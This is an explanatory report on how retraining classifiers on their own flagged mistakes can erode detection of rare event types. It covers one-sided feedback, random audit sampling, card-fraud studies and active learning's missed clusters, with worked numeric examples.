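# Retraining Classifiers on Their Own Mistakes and the Effect on Rare-Event Coverage

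## How a classifier is retrained on its mistakes, and what can be lost

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, often just two. A bank's fraud detector separates fraudulent card payments from genuine ones, a malware scanner separates malicious files from clean ones, and a chatbot's safety filter separates harmful messages from harmless ones. Engineers train a classifier by giving a learning algorithm a large set of past cases, each with a label that gives the right answer. The algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels.

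In error-driven retraining, a team collects cases that the current version of a classifier got wrong, finds the right answers, and trains the next version on a dataset that includes those cases or gives them extra weight. This often fixes the weakness that prompted the retraining, but it can also make the classifier worse at catching rare kinds of events. The team may not notice, because those events barely affect the usual performance figures.

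### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hypothetical detector receives 1,000,000 cases a day. Of these, 200 are events, the cases it should catch, and the rest are harmless. Events that resemble one another, such as frauds from a single scheme, belong to the same type. Type A accounts for 180 of the 200 daily events and type B for 20. A type C event occurs about once a month, or once in roughly 30 million cases.

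The model gives each case a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the case is an event. The operators set an alert threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it for a person to check. Staffing often decides where the threshold sits. Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, describe a detector of network attacks at Google whose threshold depends on how many tickets the company wants its analysts to investigate in a day. The invented detector flags 1,000 cases a day, with this result:

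| | Events per day | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 180 | 171 | 9 | 95% |
| Type B | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| A and B together | 200 | 175 | 25 | 87.5% |

Recall is the share of real events that the detector flags, here 175 of 200. The other 25 are misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real events, here 175 of 1,000, or 17.5%. The other 825 flags are false alarms, or false positives.

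Harmless cases outnumber events about 5,000 to one, so a detector can wrongly flag fewer than one harmless case in a thousand and still have a precision of only 17.5%. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports a five-month live trial in which a new model had slightly lower precision. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the model, or 13%. They confirmed 71 of 1,925 from the existing hand-written rules, or under 4%.

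Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is nearly useless when events are this rare. The invented detector makes 850 errors in a million cases, an accuracy of 99.915%. If the operators flagged nothing, the errors would fall to 200 and accuracy would rise to 99.98%.

### The loop

Teams deploy a classifier, collect and label its mistakes, retrain it and deploy it again. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe this process for card payments in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, based on their industrial partner's routine. A classifier scores each authorised payment. Investigators check as many of the riskiest payments as they can, calling the cardholders and recording each payment as genuine or fraudulent. Cardholders report some other frauds themselves, sometimes after a long delay. Payments that nobody disputes within a set period enter the training set as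 genuine, including any fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed. The system usually updates the classifier once, at the end of each day. The new version then selects the payments that investigators check the next day, so each version partly determines the training data for the next.

Google uses a similar loop. Deliberately loose text-matching rules pick suspicious commands out of as many as 250 billion log events a day. The classifier scores those commands, and analysts investigate the handful of tickets that result. Their verdicts, including both true detections and false alarms, go into a feedback dataset for the next periodic training run. Momeni and colleagues report that precision generally improved over time. However, precision can rise while recall falls, and recall is much harder to track when the team learns the truth only about cases the system flagged (one-sided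 feedback).

SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, an entry in a catalogue of practices for machine-learning teams, recommends automating the whole cycle. Low-confidence predictions, unusual inputs, known errors and user corrections go to a review queue. Once enough new data has passed quality checks and been labelled, it triggers retraining. The team then repeats the full evaluation, and the system automatically reverts to the old version if the new one does worse. One of the quality checks compares incoming data with the current training set to confirm that it is relevant. This is a sensible way to keep out junk, but it might well exclude a lone type C event unlike anything the team has collected before.

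A major reason to keep retraining a classifier is drift, a change over time in the cases that arrive or in how they relate to their labels. For example, fraudsters change their methods. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trade-off in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. A model that adapts too readily to new data loses what it learned from older data (called forgetting), but one that preserves too much of the old cannot learn the new.

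Training a classifier on its errors is about as old as machine learning. Around 1960 the operators of the Mark I perceptron, an early learning machine, could choose to correct it only when its response to an image was wrong. Boosting, a family of methods from around 1990, trains a series of simple classifiers, giving more weight each time to the examples the last one got wrong, and combines them by a vote. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, noted that it seems especially susceptible to noisy data. The closest precedent for today's retraining loop comes from image detection. In the mid-1990s Sung and Poggio trained a face detector, ran it over images, and added the patches it mistook for faces to the training set as examples of non-faces. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, describe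 how this technique, now usually called hard negative mining, became standard over two decades, partly because a detector may face 100,000 background patches for every object. Their own version selects the hardest examples afresh at every training step, and it improved results on the standard benchmarks. But people had already marked the objects in those training images, so misses were as visible as false alarms, whereas a fraud detector has no such labels to reveal the cases it misses.

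### Rare classes and rare types

Events are rare among all cases, and some types are rare even among events. The computer scientist Gary Weiss defined these two kinds of rarity separately but studied them together, because they cause many of the same problems for learning algorithms. Weiss, in *Mining with Rarity* (2004), gives the example of 937 satellite images of which 41 show oil slicks. Oil slicks are a rare class there: a category with a label of its own and few members. A rare case, in Weiss's vocabulary, is a small region inside a category, as non-flying birds are among birds. ("Rare type" is the clearer term where every item that arrives is a case.)

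In practice, rare classes and rare cases differ in whether they have their own label. Engineers can add more events to a training set by selecting examples labelled "event". But types A, B and C all carry that label, so nobody can deliberately add more of B until somebody has noticed that B exists. In *Mining with Rare Cases*, Weiss calls rare classes trivial to identify for this reason, and holds that rare cases can be identified only in artificial test problems. Later medical studies show that this was too pessimistic about what experts and clustering can do, but rare classes are still easier to identify.

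Weiss also distinguishes relative rarity from absolute rarity. Type B is relatively rare because it makes up a small share of all events, but about 7,300 B events occur each year, which is plenty to learn from if the team can find them. Only about 12 type C events occur each year. This is absolute rarity, and even perfect record-keeping would leave very little to train on.

Overall recall doesn't show what happens to each type of event. Suppose a retrained version of the invented detector catches 177 of the A events and none of the B events. Recall rises from 87.5% to 88.5%. With the same 1,000 flags a day, precision rises from 17.5% to 17.7%, and accuracy rises too. All three measures improve even though the detector no longer catches any type B events. Measuring recall separately for each type, which this report calls rare-event coverage, reveals the loss, as recall goes from 95% to 98%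 for A and from 20% to zero for B. A loss in type C is even harder to see in overall recall, because missing the month's only C event lowers that month's figure by less than 0.02 of a percentage point.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) added finer labels to the x-rays used to test a hip-fracture model. The model's recall was 98.1% overall but 91.1% on cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thighbone. Cervical fractures were an eighth of the total, but at these rates they account for more than half of the missed fractures.

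The same researchers also examined a chest x-ray model's errors on pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A radiologist who read through the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain in the image. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The team then measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, separately for images with and without a drain. It was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, against 0.87 overall. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, the ones whose lives are at risk. The problem came to light only when someone read the errors, which is a good reason to collect them.

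Routine checks still overlook such groups. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to cluster medical images by their visual features and the classifier's predictions, without any patient records. In chest x-rays, it repeatedly found clusters with accuracy below 60%, while most clusters were around 90%. No group defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex had shown accuracy that low. In skin images, it found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was 5%. Nearly all of the errors in that cluster must have been false alarms because so few of the lesions were malignant. The cluster is therefore striking evidence of a hidden weak spot, but it provides little information about missed cancers.

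*Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the attributes available to developers do not always match the groups on which a medical model fails. Averaging results across groups is also common outside medicine. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) says that standard industry leaderboards rarely report results by subgroup.

### What retraining does to a rare type

One would expect retraining on mistakes to help type B, because B makes up 10% of events but 16 of the 25 misses, or 64%. If the team collected all the misses and labelled them correctly, B's share of that set would be more than six times its share of all events, and the team would not need to know that B was a separate type. Some methods for protecting neglected groups rely on this concentration, giving more weight to examples on which an earlier model did poorly and so reducing the need for group labels.

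However, the day's errors also include 825 false alarms, which make up 97% of the total and are far easier to find. Training on them lowers the scores of similar cases, some of which are real events. Momeni and colleagues give a small example using a hand-written rule that searches for reverse shells, which are commands that make a compromised machine connect to an attacker and hand over control. The rule raises a false alarm on a harmless command that only tests whether a network port is open. An engineer sees that a genuine attack contains the characters ">&" and the harmless command does not, so the engineer changes the rule to require those characters. This removes the false alarm, but the rule no longer detects reverse shells that work without them. A learning algorithm could learn the same requirement from the same few examples.

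Events can also be lost when people check only a fixed number of alerts. If they check the 1,000 highest-scoring cases, an update that raises the scores of type A events, or of harmless cases resembling them, can push a type B event from 990th place to 1,010th, where nobody checks it even though its own score hasn't changed.

In an experiment on factory inspection, correcting false alarms improved some detectors and made others worse. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, used a detector that stores features of small image patches from normal products and scores a new image by its distance from that store. To correct a false alarm, they added the patches of the wrongly flagged image to the store, which changes the detector without retraining it in the strict sense. They tried this on 15 categories of product and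 material, each with its own detector, and measured the effect on images not used in the corrections. Among detectors that already had a full training set, four improved, and the one for metal nuts went from an AUC of 0.900 to 0.998. Six stayed flat or got worse. The researchers then added only patches sufficiently unlike those already in the store. This removed the damage in most of the affected categories, though one remained significantly worse, and the AUC for metal nuts was 0.989.

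Two details of that experiment are relevant to rare events. The corrections came from known answers, so wrong labels did not cause the harm. Nearly all the gain came from correcting false alarms, while the edits meant to fix missed defects had almost no effect. Because each category had its own detector, the experiment cannot show one type gaining at another's expense within a single model, which is the danger for B.

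Most daily updates will contain no example of type C, so any effect they have on its detection is a side effect of learning about something else. Error-driven retraining can raise coverage of B above 20% and give the detector a reasonable chance of catching C, or it can reduce both while overall recall stays at 87.5% or even rises. The question is which conditions lead to each outcome.

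## Finding the mistakes: which errors the system ever sees

A team can retrain a classifier only on the mistakes it finds. Analysts check only the cases that the hypothetical detector flags, so each day they find all 825 false alarms and none of the 25 misses. The log of known mistakes therefore contains only harmless cases that scored too high, and each one trains the next model to flag less.

The team could also train on the 175 correct detections, as Google does with its analysts' verdicts. That keeps the model from learning to flag nothing, but the detections are a skewed sample too. Type A events outnumber type B events nine to one in the traffic, and about 43 to one (171 to 4) among the detections. The four B events are probably unusual for their type, since the detector gave most B events low scores. If the detector never flags a type, the team has no examples of it and no sign that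 any are missing.

The bias can also run the other way, as in Sculley's (2007) example of spam filters whose users never open the spam folder. Those users see the spam that gets through but not the genuine messages that the filter hid, so the known mistakes are all misses, and retraining on them makes the filter block more. The direction of the bias depends on which of the two decisions people check. Fraud teams, security analysts and most others who look for rare events check what the system flags, so they don't see the misses.

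### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study one-sided feedback under the name "apple tasting", which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, explain the name with the example of a packing plant where a worker tries to spot bad apples by eye. The worker can be sure about an apple only by tasting it, and the plant can't sell a bitten apple. Tasting an apple corresponds to flagging a case, and a bad apple corresponds to an event.

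*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol as a game of T rounds. In each round, the algorithm sees a case's features and predicts its hidden label, 1 or 0. It learns the true label only if it predicts 1. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, including those the algorithm never finds out about. An adversary picks the cases, so the guarantees hold in the worst case.

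Many simple learning algorithms, including the perceptron, change only when a prediction is found to be wrong. Suppose such an algorithm wrongly predicts that apples with a certain brown speck are sound. If nobody tastes them, the mistake isn't found, and the algorithm can keep making the same prediction indefinitely. More data doesn't help, because none of the new labels are for speckled apples.

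An example from Raman and colleagues shows why the problem is worst when events are rare. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many kinds of apple is bad. With full feedback, the algorithm can predict "sound" until its first mistake, which reveals the bad kind, so it makes only one mistake. Under apple tasting, the same policy never learns anything, and the adversary can send the bad kind in every round. Tasting every new kind also fails, because the adversary can keep sending new kinds that are sound. Even the best possible algorithm makes mistakes in proportion to √T over T rounds. If instead exactly one kind is sound, the algorithm can taste every apple until it finds a sound one, which is its only mistake.

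The remedy is to taste a random sample of the apples that look sound. To estimate roughly how many, let M₋ be the largest number of misses the algorithm would make if it always got the label. If it tastes each apple that looks sound with probability p, it wastes at most about pT tastes out of T apples. Each of the M₋ errors repeats about 1/p times before a taste reveals it, which makes about M₋/p misses. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(TM₋).

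Nobody knows M₋ in advance, and often nobody knows T. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) therefore gives a rule that adjusts itself: taste an apple that looks sound with probability √((m+1)/t). *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020), which uses the rule, describes m as the number of mistakes and t as the number of apples tasted so far. But the rule's guarantee holds only if t counts every apple that has arrived, and the rule makes most sense if m counts only the misses that tasting has revealed. On that reading, the tasting rate falls over time and rises whenever tasting reveals a miss.

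If no check found a miss, the probability of a check with the invented detector would fall from one in 1,000 at the end of the first day to about one in 19,000, or 52 checks a day, at the end of a year. The rule would have used about 38,000 checks by then, enough to find roughly one miss.

Raman and colleagues state the guarantee as a bound on the expected number of mistakes, which is at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋), where M₊ is the largest number of false alarms the original algorithm would make with full feedback. The 2000 paper also proves a lower bound that grows with √(TM₋), unless M₊ is smaller than that, so no algorithm can do much better in general. As T grows, the ratio of √T to T approaches zero, so the long-run error rate can go to zero.

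This guarantee is much less reassuring for rare events than it sounds. The hypothetical detector receives 365 million cases a year, of which 73,000 are events. If it flagged nothing, it would make 73,000 mistakes. The guarantee allows more than 76,000 mistakes once M₋ reaches four, even before adding M₊. Because the theory counts a wasted check as being just as bad as a miss, it's hard to beat flagging nothing.

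Later work has extended the theory, but the bounds still contain the square root. Raman and colleagues resolved the case the original researchers had left open, where no available rule fits all the labels, for example because some are noisy. They measured regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule, and proved that the lowest achievable regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T). Here L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic algorithm under full feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first widely applicable method that uses no randomness, for the case where some rule fits every label. It makes at most on the order of √(LT log T) mistakes.

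*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the order in which it considers the cases, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview first. When some rule fits every label, choosing the order sometimes cuts the mistakes to the order of log n for n cases, because the algorithm can start where a label is most informative. When no rule fits, the regret is again roughly √n at best. A team that reviews stored cases could choose their order, but a team that must decide on each payment as it arrives couldn't.

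Some teams can't easily turn checking on and off. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) models this by penalizing the algorithm each time it switches between an action that reveals the outcome and one that reveals nothing. Its method starts a spell of checking with a small probability in each round and continues for as long as checking has done better than not checking since the spell began. A spell therefore ends quickly unless it is productive, in which case it can last indefinitely. Regret over T rounds stays of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for an older approach that treats every spell as pure exploration. Over a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. For an audit team, this suggests reserving capacity for follow-up checks after a find instead of keeping the daily number fixed.

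Researchers have adapted the random rule to collect fewer labels or more. Sculley found that it may collect more labels than a spam filter needs, and reduced the number with active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the examples to be labelled. Brantley and colleagues used a simple rule to tag the words in a text, and a classifier to predict when a human expert would disagree with the rule. The rule tagged most words as not being part of a name, and was usually right. But the few disagreements among those words were the ones that mattered, so they counted mistakes separately for each tag and raised the checking rate for the common tags. A fraud team might keep separate counts for each country or payment method, so that finding few mistakes in the largest group doesn't lower the checking rate for every group.

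Grant and Leslie replace the uniform random check with Thompson sampling. The system keeps a probability distribution over possible models, draws one at random for each case, and uses that model to decide whether to flag it. It explores most where the plausible models disagree. They proved a regret bound of order √(dT log T), where d is the number of features, and their method beat the existing ones in simulations. But their analysis assumes that the true relation between features and labels never changes. Reducing exploration over time is sensible under that assumption, but if a fraudster invented a new scheme in the second year, the system would have almost stopped checking by then.

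### Quick labels and late labels in card fraud

Feedback is less one-sided in card fraud than in apple tasting, because cardholders eventually notice many of the payments they didn't make. The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied therefore learns from the labels these late discoveries provide, as well as from investigators' same-day feedback on the riskiest cards.

The feedback does include some payments that the classifier passed. Investigators who call a cardholder go through all the recent payments on that card, so they may find a small fraud that the classifier missed a day before a larger one triggered an alert. This helps with a rare type of fraud only if its victims also suffer a type that the classifier catches.

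In an earlier version of the study, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues worked with about 160,000 payments and 304 frauds a day. Investigators could check 100 alerts a day, and the paper assumed that the late labels took seven days to arrive. A week of feedback came to 700 payments, while the 16 days of late labels used for training came to about 2.5 million. If a team puts both in one training set, the feedback has little influence on the classifier. The feedback is also more recent and may be half fraud or more, while the payments with late labels are at least a week old and almost all genuine.

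The researchers trained one classifier on each set and averaged the two fraud probabilities. With the same budget of 100 alerts, alert precision on payments from 2013 was 69.7%, against 56.3% for a single classifier trained on the pooled data. On payments from 2014 it was 65.7% against 55.9%. The 2017 study repeated the comparison on 54 million payments from 2014 and 2015, with investigators checking 100 cards a day:

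| Training data | Alert precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and late labels, separate classifiers averaged | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Every payment of the past week, correctly labelled | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and late labels pooled | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The third row is an unattainable ideal, since it needs investigators to label every payment immediately. The classifier trained only on feedback still had higher alert precision than this ideal, so a biased sample isn't always a handicap. The task was to rank the most suspicious payments, and feedback consists of suspicious payments. On AUC, which covers the whole ranking, the feedback-only classifier comes last by a wide margin. Feedback includes few low-scored payments, so it barely covers any fraud type that the system scores low.

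Because the number of alerts was fixed, higher precision also meant higher recall. At 69.7% precision, 100 alerts a day catch about 70 of the 304 daily frauds, or 23%, compared with 56, or 19%, for the pooled classifier. This worthwhile improvement came from rearranging data the bank already had. The studies don't break the frauds down by type, so the extra 14 could all be of common types.

Importance weighting, a standard correction for biased samples, counts each training case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the feedback, alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on the 2014–15 data and from 0.73 to 0.59 on the 2013 data. They attribute the drop to how the system selects cases, since the payments most likely to be fraud are also the most likely to enter the feedback and therefore get the least weight. The weighted version also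 used a different kind of random forest, which may explain some of the drop. But the same correction worked when they drew training cases at random from payments above €500, where selection didn't depend on whether the payment was fraudulent.

Whatever software the team uses, the correction can give extra weight to a case that had a small chance of selection, but it can't do anything about a case that had none. If investigators only ever see the top 100 cards, the team has no payments from lower-ranked cards to give extra weight to. A random check gives every case a known, nonzero chance of selection, which is also why an audit sample is useful for estimating recall.

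The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes recent systems that skip the investigator and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message. This produces many more labels a day, but the systems send these messages about payments with very high scores, so the larger sample is not much less biased.

### Exploring and exploiting

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered asking investigators to check some payments purely to help train the model, but rejected the idea as unworkable. They wrote that investigators would ignore the requests and that each such check would leave a riskier payment unexamined.

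Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, working with the same payment company, Worldline. They replayed 12 million payments from 60 days, with a limit of 100 checks a day. The baseline checked the 100 riskiest payments, which is called pure exploitation because it uses only what the model already knows. The exploring versions checked the 95 riskiest and five others. Choosing those five at random gave significantly lower precision than the baseline. Choosing the five the model was least certain about didn't help either.

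The experiment is good evidence that random checks hurt performance in the short run, but weak evidence that they have no benefit, because it was too small to show one. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent, so five random checks a day for 60 days would find fewer than one fraud on average. The researchers also measured success by precision among the top 100 alerts. A new type of fraud could have started on the tenth day and gone unnoticed until the end without changing that figure much. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work by Žliobaitė and others, who found that random sampling was better than sampling near the decision boundary at detecting changes in regions where the model is confident.

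One method beat the baseline. It kept all 100 checks on the riskiest payments, then picked 1,000 unchecked payments at random each day and added them to the training set as genuine. Precision rose by 5.84%. The random payments gave the model ordinary cases to compare with the suspicious ones, which is a large part of what a random audit would have provided, without any extra checks. On average, about two payments in each batch of 1,000 were frauds, which the model then learned to treat as genuine. Because nobody checks the random payments, this method finds none of the frauds the system missed.

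### What a random check costs

The hypothetical detector leaves 999,000 cases unflagged each day, and 25 of them are events. An unflagged case picked uniformly at random therefore has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being a missed event. If the team checks 1,000 unflagged cases a day, which doubles its workload, it finds one missed event about every 40 days on average. It has a 37% chance of finding none in the first 40 days, and it needs about 120 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

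The wait is longer for any single type:

| | Missed events | Average wait for one find, at 1,000 random checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 9 a day | 111 days |
| Type B | 16 a day | 62 days |
| A and B together | 25 a day | 40 days |
| Type C, if the detector misses all of them | 1 a month | over 80 years |

In a year, 365,000 checks would find about nine misses, roughly six of them type B. The detector's ordinary alerts find 1,460 type B events over the same period. Uniform sampling is therefore close to useless for collecting more training examples of a type that the detector sometimes catches. The six missed events would be more informative than most of the 1,460 because the detector fails to recognise them, but six is very few.

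A random sample is more useful for finding a type that the alerts never show. The retrained version of the detector that catches no type B events misses all 20 that occur each day. At 1,000 random checks a day, the team would find the first one after about 50 days, by which time the detector would have missed 1,000. If that find led the team to restore the old recall of 20%, the detector would catch four more events a day, or 1,460 a year. That works out at 34 checks per event over the first year, which is high compared with about six for ordinary alerts, but not unreasonable. The team could have seen the loss of type B on the first day by running the new version on stored B events, so the reason for random checks is to find types that nobody has on file.

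Grant and Leslie's version of apple tasting allows a miss and a check to have different costs, which gives a simple test of whether a check's immediate benefit justifies its cost. If a check costs one unit whatever it finds, and a miss costs c units, a check is worth making when the chance of an event is above 1/c. For a random unflagged case, a miss would have to cost more than 40,000 checks, or $200,000 if a check costs $5. Hardly any card fraud is that large, but an intrusion into a company's network might be. The test leaves out what the team learns from a find, so it is too strict for a type of miss that will recur and that the team can fix once it knows about it.

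Random checks make more sense as an addition to checking alerts than as a replacement for some of it. If a team with a fixed 1,000 checks a day moves 50 of them from the lowest-ranked alerts to random cases, it will find one miss in about 800 days. If even one in 50 of those alerts is a real event, the team loses one event a day, or about 800 events it would have caught for each miss it finds. That loss is hard to justify, and Carcillo and colleagues' result is what one would expect given such a loss. Different people could do the additional checks, or the team could use an automatic test that is too slow to run on every case.

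Separate staffing also avoids a problem with incentives. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that investigators may start to ignore alerts when too many are false. An audit sample is almost all harmless by design, so if it were mixed into the alert queue, investigators would learn that the queue isn't worth their time. Random checks also make investigators look worse if a manager judges them by the frauds they find each day.

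The people burdened by random checks are mostly not the people who benefit. The organisation pays for the staff now. Honest customers get a phone call about a payment that was fine, and if the checks use part of the alert budget, some fraud victims won't get the call that would have stopped the fraud. In other fields the burden can be heavier. Checking an unflagged patient may mean an invasive test, and checking an unflagged chat means a stranger reads it. The benefit goes to later victims of a type of harm that nobody has noticed yet, who can't ask for the checks. An organisation that bases its decision on next quarter's losses will therefore probably check less than it should.

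Random checks are least worth paying for where misses come to light anyway. A card issuer eventually learns about many of its missed frauds from customers, at no charge, so random checks would mostly duplicate those reports and add only the frauds that customers overlook. A company looking for intruders who copy data and leave may get no such reports, and a hospital may not learn of a missed finding until the patient is much sicker. In both cases, some random checking is hard to do without. It should also continue at a steady rate, unlike the rate in the 2000 rule, which falls towards zero. After a year, the rule would reach 52 checks a day, and at that rate a new type with 20 events a day would go unnoticed for more than two and a half years on average.

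None of this helps with type C. Even with 100,000 random checks a day, a hundred times the detector's current number of alerts, the team would find one type C event in about ten months. To find events that rare, the team has to target its checks rather than sample at random.

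## Searching for rare cases that the error log does not contain

The usual way to target checks is uncertainty sampling, the most popular form of active learning, which asks for labels where the classifier is least certain. After each round of training, the algorithm picks the unlabelled cases that score closest to the boundary between "event" and "harmless". People label these cases, and the next round of training includes their labels. This works well for placing the boundary precisely, since a label on an obvious case rarely moves it.

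For the hypothetical detector, uncertainty sampling would mean checking the cases just below the alert threshold. Suppose one of the day's missed type B events ranks 1,050th out of a million and another ranks 600,000th. A team that checks the 100 cases below the threshold will find the first event and miss the second. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost call an error a known unknown if the model had low confidence in its answer, and an unknown unknown if the model was confident and wrong. Uncertainty sampling finds known unknowns but avoids unknown unknowns, because it skips the cases with confident scores.

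The problem is worst for types of case that are missing from the training data. Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* that a standard classifier can't be uncertain about a class it has never observed. It has learned to tell apart only the kinds of case in its training set, and an unfamiliar event may fall far from any boundary between them.

### A group that the algorithm never checks

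Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a simple example in which all the cases lie in four groups along a line. Each classifier is a single cut that labels everything to its right an event and everything to its left harmless.

| Group, from left to right | Share of cases | True label | Errors if the cut is in the middle of group 3 | Errors if the cut is between groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
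| 1 | 45% | Harmless | None | None |
| 2 | 5% | Event | All of group 2 | None |
| 3 | 5% | Left half harmless, right half event | None | Left half of group 3 |
| 4 | 45% | Event | None | None |
| All cases | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The algorithm starts with labels for a few random cases. If it draws five, there is a 59% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. In that case, it puts its first cut about midway between those groups, which is inside group 3. The most uncertain cases are the ones next to the cut, so it keeps requesting labels in group 3 and adjusting the cut there. Group 2 lies well to the left, where the classifier confidently labels everything harmless, so the algorithm never requests the labels that would correct it.

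Even with unlimited labels, the algorithm settles on a cut with a 5% error rate when 2.5% is possible. Labels for random cases would eventually lead to the better cut. The two error rates look similar, but recall on group 2 is zero with the algorithm's cut and 100% with the better one. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse with many features, because there are more places for such a group to lie.

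In this example, the algorithm can fix the problem by keeping every cut that fits the labels so far (the version space), rather than committing to one, and requesting a label whenever those cuts disagree about a case. After the first few labels, any cut between the two large groups is still possible. Some of these cuts put group 2 on the left and others put it on the right, so the algorithm requests a label from group 2. Dasgupta describes a version that also handles noisy labels. But this approach reduces the number of labels needed only if the remaining classifiers soon agree about most cases, and with rare events they often don't.

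### The missed cluster effect

The general problem is called the missed cluster effect. Active learning settles on a boundary early and never samples some clusters of relevant cases, which lowers recall but may leave precision high. In a fraud detector, a cluster would be a type of fraud.

The term "missed cluster" comes from text classification. In 2007, Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen reported in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* that about a third of the relevant documents in a large collection of Reuters news stories were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. They also ran 200 rounds on each of 43 news categories, starting from five relevant and five irrelevant stories. In one mid-sized category, recall reached 54%, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the labels. Precision was 83%, so a team that tracked only precision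 would have had little reason to worry. In one small category, precision was 100% but recall was 6%. Missed clusters may not be the only cause of that low recall, since the algorithm had found only 15 relevant stories to learn from.

To remedy this, they picked ten words that were unusually common in the labelled stories and considered only unlabelled stories containing at least one of them. In the mid-sized category, relevant stories were about 15 times as common in this subset as in the whole pool, and recall rose from 54% to about 69%. The method helped most in categories that made up between 0.04% and 4.3% of the stories, and made no difference in smaller ones. Events make up 0.02% of the hypothetical detector's cases, which would put them among the categories the method didn't help.

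A more flexible classifier can have the same problem. In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) describe three clusters on a line, A, B and C, and a classifier that can draw several boundaries. If the first labels come only from A and B, the algorithm refines the boundary between them and treats everything in C as B. They also built a dataset to provoke the effect, mixing news sentences that named people with a larger number of biomedical sentences that named cancers. When the first labelled sentences contained neither kind of name, the algorithm went through more than 4,000 words before it began to learn the people's names. If they had stopped earlier, performance on the cancer names would have looked reasonable.

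Tomanek and colleagues found that some conditions make the effect milder. If a rare class resembles a common one or occurs alongside it, the algorithm may pick up rare examples by accident. In two more natural collections of text, 26% and 31% of the sentences that contained the common class also contained the rare one, so labelling whole sentences brought in rare examples that the algorithm hadn't looked for. Fraud investigators get the same benefit when they review all the recent payments on a card.

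### Asking people to search

A person who knows what hate speech is can find examples with a search engine in minutes. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, compared this kind of search, which they call guided learning, with active learning. They worked with AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages for advertisers who didn't want to appear next to objectionable content. Such content made up between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million, depending on the category.

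In experiments on six text datasets, guided learning improved the classifier much faster than uncertainty sampling did. The researchers then removed positive examples from one dataset to create imbalances of up to 10,000 negatives per positive. At the highest ratio, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single positive among 10,000 labeled examples.

Searching for an example may cost more than labelling one that the computer supplies. On a dataset with about 80 negatives per positive, searching and labelling gave equal value when a search cost about eight times as much as a label. AdSafe could get several hundred positive pages from online workers, each for about twice the cost of labelling a page. A search should be worth far more than eight labels where events are much rarer, as they are for the hypothetical team, which needs about 40,000 random checks to find one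 missed event.

Attenberg and Provost got the best results by combining search with uncertainty sampling. They started with search and switched to uncertainty sampling once further searching brought little improvement. Search supplied varied examples of the rare class, and uncertainty sampling then refined the boundary around them.

However, the researchers only simulated the search in these experiments. They drew positives at random from data that was already labeled, so every positive was equally likely to be found. A random draw of 100 events from the hypothetical detector's traffic would include about ten of type B, but an analyst who had heard only of the type A scheme might search for a week and find none.

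### Why one example is worth so much

In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016), Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues worked out how many labels a search can save in theory. Suppose that cases are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and that the events are the cases inside an unknown interval. An algorithm that may get at most a share ε of cases wrong needs on the order of 1/ε labels if it can only request labels for cases it chooses. If somebody first gives it one event, it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels.

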